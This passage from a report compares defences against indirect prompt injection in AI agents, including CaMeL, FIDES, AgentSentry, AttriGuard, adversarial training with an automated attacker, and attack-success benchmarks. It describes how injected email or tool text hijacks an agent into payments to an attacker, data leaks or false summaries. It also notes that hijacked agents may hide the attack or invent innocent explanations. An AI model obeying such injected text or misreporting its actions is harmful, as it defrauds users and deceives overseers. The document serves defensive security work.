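3. Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the whole text. The software then shows the text to a model separately and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software has the model delete the passage that triggered the call.

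With both the extraction and the trigger check, the strongest of the fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, but task completion fell sharply on all three models. On Qwen3 32B, it fell from 84% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues used extraction alone on that model, the agent completed 64% of tasks, and the average attack success rate was still below 1%. That average includes a condition without any attacks, which lowers it slightly.

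AttriGuard, a defence released by He and colleagues in March 2026, checks each tool call before it runs. It repeats the agent's latest step with a weakened version of everything the tools have returned. An order to make a payment, for example, becomes a neutral report that the email mentions a payment. The agent should still propose the payment if the clerk asked for it. If the agent proposed it only because of the order in the email, it should no longer do so, and AttriGuard blocks the call. If the agent proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the clerk's request.

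In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, the mildest version of the rewriting let 12% of attacks succeed, while the standard version stopped them all. Giving the agent only the rewritten text also stopped every attack but reduced task completion from 71% to 62%. AttriGuard so uses the rewritten text for comparison and lets the agent work from the original.

Zhang and colleagues first published AgentSentry in February 2026 and have since revised it. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry can repeat the agent's next step under up to four conditions without carrying out any tool calls. The conditions vary whether the agent receives the user's request or a question about whether the retrieved text is trying to direct it, and whether the suspicious passages in that text are kept or removed. If a proposed payment disappears when the passages are removed, the passages probably caused it. AgentSentry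 also looks for a gradual shift over several steps, because an injected instruction may take effect later.

When AgentSentry detects an attack, it removes the injected passages and lets the agent continue the task. In a test of office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92% of them, compared with 55% when AgentSentry used the same detection method but stopped the task after finding an attack.

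| Check | Attack success on AgentDojo, without and with the check | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the check | Success of adaptive attacks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Result Parsing, with both steps | 22–30%, 0–0.5% (strongest attack) | gpt-oss-120b: 62%, 48%; Llama 3.1 70B: 49%, 29%; Qwen3 32B: 84%, 45% | Not reported | Extra model calls for tool results |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 17%, 0%; Llama 3.3 70B: 15%, 0% | Gemini: 58%, 67%; Llama: 60%, 54% | Gemini: 7%; Llama: 10% | About three times the running time |
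| AgentSentry | 26–39%, 0% (three models) | GPT-4o: 78%, 76%; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 72%, 75%; Qwen3-Max: 86%, 80% | 2 of 19 attacks | About twice the running time |

The rows cannot be compared directly because the researchers used different models and attacks. Each team also used fewer than 100 ordinary tasks, so changes of a few percentage points in usefulness may be due to chance.

With AgentSentry, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models, though Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.39%. In a separate test of attacks that took effect over longer tasks, 11 of 96 succeeded. AgentSentry also interfered with 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks in the main test and nine of 96 in the longer one. The DeBERTa classifier interfered with far more, but if the manufacturer ran 1,000 tasks a day, AgentSentry would still interfere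 unnecessarily with at least 20 of them.

AttriGuard did worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Attacks succeeded 1.5% to 7.3% of the time, depending on the model, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. They were testing a rival to their own system on different models, so the comparison isn't neutral. But it suggests that AttriGuard's original 0% attack success rate may not carry over to other products. AgentSentry's 0% rate also comes from its own designers.

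None of the three methods reliably catches false information that looks like ordinary data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be bypassed if a search for a payee's details returns the attacker's address. The attacker's account number would have the right format, and it is one of the fields the assistant needs. The paper by He and colleagues excludes cases where the user lets outside text fully determine a critical argument. A clerk who asks the assistant to pay whatever account an invoice gives is doing something close to this. Both adaptive attacks that got past AgentSentry presented a false recipient as a plausible fact.

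### Training against an attacker that also learns

Nasr and colleagues criticised training on fixed attacks, arguing that in other areas of machine learning, only training against attacks that keep adapting has given meaningful protection. Providers now do something closer to this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and is rewarded for good outcomes. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. In its browser extension, Claude Opus 4.5 and a new set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate to about 1% against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. Anthropic says this is still a meaningful risk.

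Training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one copy on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. They then tried new kinds of attack on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. At worst, the copy trained on the larger set had 19 tasks hijacked, compared with 11 for the other copy. The copy trained on the larger set did worse in three of four such comparisons.

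The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new technique, and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. One of the retrained models completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. If a vendor says it has trained or tested its model on thousands of attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques they covered.

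OpenAI also aims for variety but uses far more computing power. It trained GPT-Red, the attacker that hijacked the vending machine, at the same time as a group of defending models.

1. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how a defending model responds and tries again.
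3. Training rewards GPT-Red for a successful attack, and rewards the defending model for resisting and completing its original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

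GPT-Red also outperformed human attackers in one comparison, finding a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. A year earlier, the human contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study had broken every defence in a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for an automated search. Providers can now generate strong attacks for training without waiting for human experts. Criminals may eventually build similar tools, which is why OpenAI does not release GPT-Red.

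OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-Red attacks it with direct prompt injections. The term "direct" may mislead buyers, because OpenAI's post shows a type of attack it calls direct inside a tool result, which most writers would call indirect. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure is better evidence of resistance to that attacker than to others. Trajectory Labs' injections succeeded against the same model in 19% of attempts when no automatic reviewer was in use.

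## System designs that limit the damage when the model is fooled

Even if the accounts assistant's model obeys every instruction it finds in a supplier's email, the vendor can use ordinary code to block the resulting payments. Rewording the email doesn't help an attacker, because the code doesn't judge its wording. But the protection depends on how good the code's rules are, and those rules also block some legitimate work.

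### Two rules for spotting a dangerous product

The "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that customers often combine all three themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, and that no vendor can protect them from the combination. A single tool can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read issues written by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

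Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote the rule to prevent data theft, so it doesn't cover unauthorised payments. An assistant that could only read new invoices and schedule payments would have little to leak, but a malicious email could still get it to pay a thief. The rule is also too strict for many office jobs. The accounts assistant has to read suppliers' emails, check them against confidential contracts and write back, so it needs all three capabilities.

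Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be subject to a person's approval or another reliable check. This rule applies to the payment-only assistant because it reads outsiders' text, has access to a sensitive system and moves money.

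Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a Meta diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too generous. An agent with no access to private data could still post an attacker's text on public websites in the company's name. An agent that can't act could still tell the clerk that an inflated invoice matches the contract. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't prevent false answers, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without thinking. Counting properties by session leaves another gap, because an instruction the assistant saves to memory in one session can take effect in a later one, when the assistant has different permissions.

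The Rule of Two can also be too strict. Once the assistant has read a supplier's email, it needs supervision for the rest of the session, even to make a payment whose details the clerk typed in full. To avoid this, the software has to track where each piece of data came from.

### Separating the planner from the reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The reader, which Willison calls the quarantined model, processes emails and documents but has no tools.

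Ordinary software connects the reader and the planner. When the reader extracts an account number from an email, the software stores it under a name, such as "invoice account". The planner can use that name in a tool call without seeing the number, and the software fills in the number when the call runs. An injected instruction can still fool the reader, but the reader has no tools to carry it out.

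The reader can still return a false value. Debenedetti and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. An attacker who has tampered with the notes can get the reader to return a different address. The planner then follows the right steps but sends the document to the attacker. In the accounts assistant, the same weakness would let an attacker change the account number in a payment the clerk had requested.

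### How CaMeL checks a payment

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It does this before anything reads an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
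3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter has the reader extract it in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a security policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

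Information-flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity, and enforcing in code where data with each label may go. Computer scientists developed it decades before language models existed.

For the clerk's request to pay the steel supplier if the invoice matches the contract, the planner might write something like this:

```
email    = read_email("steel supplier", "invoice")
invoice  = reader("Extract the amount, due date and account", email)
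contract = search_contracts("steel supplier")
matches  = reader("Does the invoice match?", invoice, contract)
if matches:
    schedule_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount, invoice.due_date)
```

Suppose the email contains an injected instruction and the reader obeys it.

| What the attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| A second payment | The program contains only one payment, and the email can't add another |
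| A different bank account | The label shows that the account number came from an email, so the policy check in step 5 refuses the payment |
| An inflated invoice approved | The reader wrongly reports a match, and the real supplier gets too much unless the policy also limits the amount |
| A false summary for the clerk | The clerk receives it |

The policy would also block legitimate payments, because an honest supplier's account number comes from an email too. To fix this, the vendor would have to add a tool that looks up the supplier's approved account, and the planner would have to use that account instead of the one on the invoice. Legitimate payments would then go through, and the attacker's number would never reach the payment system.

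The amount is harder, because it has to come from the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount came from untrusted data. That policy would protect the manufacturer from inflated invoices, but somebody would have to confirm the amount of every invoice before the assistant could pay it. A policy that accepts any amount up to the contract price would be more practical.

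*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a mathematical basis for this kind of protection. It proves that, in its formal model, changing data labelled untrusted cannot change any value the system treats as trusted. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, so it does not apply if the vendor labels the supplier record as trusted but lets the assistant edit it from an email.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also depends on trusting the user's request. If the clerk pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planner treats any instruction in it as the clerk's own. The planner also reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could influence the plan.

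Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this burden among CaMeL's limitations and say they have not fully solved prompt injection. Willison, who has struggled with similar settings despite two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies. For an enterprise product, the vendor could write most of the policies, but the manufacturer would then need to know what those policies permit.

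CaMeL has a privacy advantage that may matter to some buyers. The planner needs a powerful model, but it is never given the contents of emails or contracts. A smaller model on the manufacturer's own computers could read those, so the planner's provider would receive the clerk's request but not the documents.

CaMeL normally detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it, perhaps after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before any of it runs. It maps every path the program could take, then uses a model checker, a standard tool for verifying software, to look for paths that break a rule, such as one requiring a person's confirmation before any payment. If it finds one, the planner receives that path as an example and can write a new program. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops. CaMeL also still has to check anything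 that depends on actual values while the program runs.

### FIDES and its two labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from a Microsoft team. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label can list who may read the data.

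When the software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label on each count. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result. Suppose the accounts staff and the steel supplier may read the steel contract, while the accounts staff and the copper supplier may read the copper contract:

{accounts, steel supplier} ∩ {accounts, copper supplier} = {accounts}

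A comparison of the two contracts can therefore go to the accounts staff but to neither supplier. A destination allow-list can't make this distinction.

FIDES enforces two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to take it and its important arguments are trusted. A message can go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read the data in it. Vendors can adjust the policies for each tool, for example by requiring an email's recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in its body.

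CaMeL's planner writes its whole program in advance, but FIDES's planner can work step by step. Much like the Dual LLM pattern, FIDES stores untrusted results under names and shows the planner only the names. To learn more, the planner can either open the hidden text, which makes its whole context untrusted and rules out later payments, or have the reader model answer a question in a restricted format, such as yes or no. The policy may allow actions based on such an answer, because an attacker can do little with one yes or no.

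Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't prevent false summaries. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader return an empty summary, which the planner then sends to the right person. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call, but not what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent used. Blocking this indirect leak too would prevent almost any outside action after the agent had read something confidential.

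### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model.

| | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

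The completion rates are for tasks with no attack. Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. That is a large drop, but simply adding label checks to an ordinary agent lowered completion further, to 42%.

AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them and judged that none was a real success. Across their tests, they discounted attacks that the policy had blocked, attacks that only altered text, and Slack messages that the policy allowed. "Zero attacks" here therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though a company might well object to an attacker's message reaching its staff.

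The test used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which would be a serious weakness if it were testing a classifier. That matters less here because FIDES refuses a payment based on its label, whatever the email's wording, so an attacker would need a wrong label or a missing rule. When FIDES's checks were switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open untrusted text and then act on it.

Better models lose less performance under these designs. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden values. CaMeL's heavy losses in the SARA tests came with cheap models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest.

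Each question to the reader also adds tokens and time, because it is another model call. Large documents can be an exception, because the planner no longer has to process them. A vendor should be able to measure the difference on a customer's own tasks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers usually make an unfair comparison between a protected agent that gets no human help and an unprotected one that can do anything without asking. In practice, many companies make unprotected agents ask a person before each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without approval. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them.

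| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

When people could approve actions, FIDES completed a similar share of tasks to the ordinary agent but needed about 19 approvals across the completed tasks, compared with the ordinary agent's 48. On another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

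This is a good argument for an accounts department, where somebody would otherwise have to approve every payment. People may also check each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject any action caused by an attack, and the experiments by Anthropic and Yan give little reason to expect that. A label check also can't replace approvals meant to catch the model's own mistakes. If the assistant misunderstands the clerk and pays the right supplier twice, both payments may pass the label check.

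### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Many products don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit what an agent can do. The paper is by researchers from companies and universities including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich. The designs' guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

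| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't read an invoice or respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The plan can't change, and an attacker can still alter what goes into the calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or a number | Detail is lost, and a malicious document can still misreport itself |
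| Dual LLM | A planner acts, and a reader without tools handles untrusted text | The planner can't respond to text it isn't allowed to see |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The program has to anticipate every case, and an attacker can still alter the content it handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer can't draw on the details of the request |

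Context minimisation addresses direct prompt injection. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into giving a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's words so they can't influence the quote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with a task similar to the manufacturer's, in which an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in one malicious file could make the agent collect other documents and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can achieve with a malicious file is to have it included among the invoices, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

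The manufacturer could use an action selector for a helpdesk that only directs staff to the right form, and map-reduce for sorting the inbox. Paying invoices needs something closer to CaMeL or FIDES, because the assistant has to carry values from a document into a payment.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

If the clerk asks the assistant to "deal with this morning's emails", the planner can't write a complete program in advance, because the steps depend on whether the emails contain invoices, complaints or meeting requests. Critics of these designs say that much useful work is like this, and that a system barely counts as an agent if it can't change its plan after reading something.

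How much this matters depends on the job. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depended on what the agent read. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks did, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because a malicious file could also contain instructions. Researchers wrote AgentDojo's tasks, so a buyer should sort its own tasks this way before choosing a design.

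Restricted answers recover some of the lost flexibility. The reader could sort each email into "invoice", "complaint" or "other", and the planner could follow a fixed procedure for each. An attacker could get an email into the wrong group but couldn't invent a new procedure. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test, so their results don't show how much they help.

PRUDENTIA can instead ask a person to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten separate actions. This is convenient if the user reads the email carefully, but the single approval also covers any malicious eleventh task hidden in it.

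Some designs give up part of the guarantee to keep more flexibility. SARA, for example, lets the agent change its plan after reading, but relies partly on language models to check each action. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also describes AuthGraph, a stricter system in which the plan can grow only at points chosen beforehand and with tools already approved.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs. That is practical for paying invoices, which follows much the same steps every time. It is much less practical for an assistant meant to handle anything in an employee's inbox. A vendor who promises both that flexibility and a guarantee should have to explain how the product provides them.

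### When one agent instructs another

Vendors increasingly build products in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting every agent with CaMeL does not necessarily protect the whole system.

The researchers built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers injected an instruction into the database. The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans, as CaMeL is designed to ensure. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent contained the summary, including the injected instruction. The messaging agent's planner treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to an outside email address as well as to Julie.

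The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies. A policy that relied on labels showing where the text came from might still have allowed the email, because the messaging agent had lost those labels.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data separately and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Standard attacks therefore seem to exploit this gap rarely, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. If the accounts assistant uses one agent for email and another for payments, the manufacturer should ask whether labels stay attached when data passes between them.

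### What a company can use today

Microsoft has gone beyond research prototypes by making FIDES available in Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. It announced this in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026). A vendor can turn on the labels, policy checks and separate reader with a short configuration. The system can also record each label and decision, which would help an investigator after an incident. Microsoft still marks the feature as experimental.

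The company has also worked with GitHub. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's MCP server can now label the data it returns, and the Copilot command-line agent has an optional experimental setting that enforces policies. The setting so far covers only some of GitHub's tools and doesn't support other companies' MCP servers. Microsoft has released a gateway that can add labels to other servers' data, but someone has to write the labelling code and choose or write a policy for each tool. Microsoft also hopes to make labels part of the MCP standard.

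Some default labels deserve scrutiny. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, although private projects often contain code that outsiders wrote. Agent Framework treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the vendor of the accounts assistant forgot to label the email tool, the software would trust a stranger's bank details, and a payment to that account could pass the integrity check.

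## How attack success is measured, and what providers' figures show

Label checks like those in FIDES work even if the model fails to detect an attack, but most products still rely partly on the model detecting attacks. The usual evidence that it will is an attack success rate.

These rates can differ widely for one model. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 0.05% against OpenAI's own attacker, 3.1% on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and 19% in a test from Trajectory Labs. All three could be accurate, because each test used different attacks and tasks. But OpenAI, which makes the model, published the lowest figure, and its competitor Anthropic published the other two.

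### What a figure depends on

Attack success depends heavily on the surface, the part of an agent's work where it can encounter malicious text. A coding agent reads source files and the output of commands. A browser agent reads web pages, while an agent with "computer use" looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. The accounts assistant works through connectors, the tools that link a model to services such as email.

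A model can resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

Attack success rates also depend on the kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues showed that defences which stop nearly all fixed attacks can collapse under adaptive ones. Some tests use attackers that are only partly adaptive. The coding figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 come from tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade had adapted to the test scenarios by attacking earlier models, but it had not adapted to Opus 5.

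A provider can test the model alone or with a product's defences switched on. Anthropic runs "probes" in many of its own products to inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Some products also offer auto mode, which checks outgoing tool calls. The manufacturer can't assume that an assistant another company has built on the same model includes either defence, so the figure for the model alone may be the relevant one.

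Testers also have to define what counts as a successful attack. Gray Swan's current benchmark covers irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, destroyed data, a compromised system or an unintended payment. If a malicious email only makes the accounts assistant tell the clerk that an inflated invoice is correct, a test of this kind doesn't record a success until somebody pays. A hijacked agent may also leave the attack out of its final reply, or invent an innocent reason for the extra step. A test that checks only whether the money moved doesn't measure how easily the clerk could have noticed the attack.

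Attack success rates also depend on which attacks are counted. Anthropic's browser figure of about 1% for Opus 4.5 is the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded. For Opus 5, Anthropic chose browser environments in which the agent always sees the attack. A test that also counted attacks the agent never reached would produce a lower rate even if the defences were no better.

### From one attempt to many

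If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, this formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%.

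Other published results show the same pattern:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's current benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's current benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
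| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time because attempts on the same scenario are correlated. If one attempt fails, the scenario is probably hard, and the next attempt is likely to fail too. Opus 5's computer-use result is an extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios.

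A simple mixture reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. Suppose that 37% of cases never give way, and that the other 63% give way 7.5% of the time on each attempt:

- One attempt: 0.63 × 0.075 = 4.7%
- Ten attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) = 34%
- One hundred attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) = 63%

The real pattern is surely less tidy, and other mixtures would fit as well. But the example shows why a success rate can level off well below 100%, and why an average can mislead a buyer. If the accounts assistant resembles the vulnerable cases, a patient attacker will almost certainly succeed, whatever the average success rate.

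The formula can also underestimate attack success, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. Buyers should therefore ask for success rates measured at several attempt counts, and use the formula only when measured rates are unavailable.

It also covers only one attacker and one target. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents each read a malicious page and such attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, an average of about 20 agents will do what the attacker wants. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the number for any particular page could be zero or in the thousands.

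### Gray Swan's benchmarks

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic used to test how the model handles tools. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases and the results no longer distinguished between models.

Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan, Anthropic, other model developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US worked on it. Participants in a competition looked for attacks on leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

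Anthropic published these results in July 2026:

| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark, the best model from another company | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 30.4% |
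| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9% |

An attacker with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than an attacker with 15 attempts against Opus 5. The comparison may have been slightly unfair to Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may include some. Trajectory Labs' results also favoured Claude over GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic paid for that work, so neither comparison is independent of Anthropic.

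Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable with the rest, because the competition's participants had attacked that model directly. For the same reason, the low scores may understate the risk. The attacks are fixed, and the people who designed them against earlier models couldn't revise them against Opus 5. The 0.2% is therefore the success rate of attacks transferred from other models, and a determined attacker might do better.

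The change of benchmark also makes earlier and later figures hard to compare. Opus 4.5's 4.7% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks and scenarios, so they don't show a twentyfold improvement in eight months. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test, so the drop in attack success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts is a fairer measure of progress.

The July table doesn't cover newer models such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6, but it does show how much the risk can differ between versions of the same model. If a vendor switched its assistant from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts would more than double.

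### Different surfaces, different rankings

Anthropic also ran coding, computer-use and browser tests with attackers that could make repeated attempts. The coding test had 40 scenarios and the computer-use test had 14, both with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test had 129 scenarios, with ten attempts each. This table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, without and with safeguards, when the models used extended thinking, a setting that makes them reason at length before they act.

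| Model | Coding, without and with probes | Computer use, without and with probes | Browser, without and with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 7.14%, 5.11% | 31.5%, 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 0.54%, 0.25% | 3.70%, 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 0.09% | 2.25%, 1.46% | 0.93%, 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 0.82%, 0.46% | 29.7%, 0% |

Choosing a model by a single benchmark can be misleading, as Mythos 5's results show. At its release, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in nearly 30% of attempts against it. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but far better in the same browser test, where it also beat Opus 5. For a company buying a browser agent, Mythos 5 would therefore have been a worse choice than Sonnet 5 unless its safeguards were on.

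Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the latest pair differ mainly in their safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A prompt injection success rate measured on the model alone should therefore apply to both.

A model's settings can affect attack success as much as the choice of model. Extended thinking reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A vendor that turns on extended thinking to get better answers could make its product easier or harder to attack, and has to test the product to find out which.

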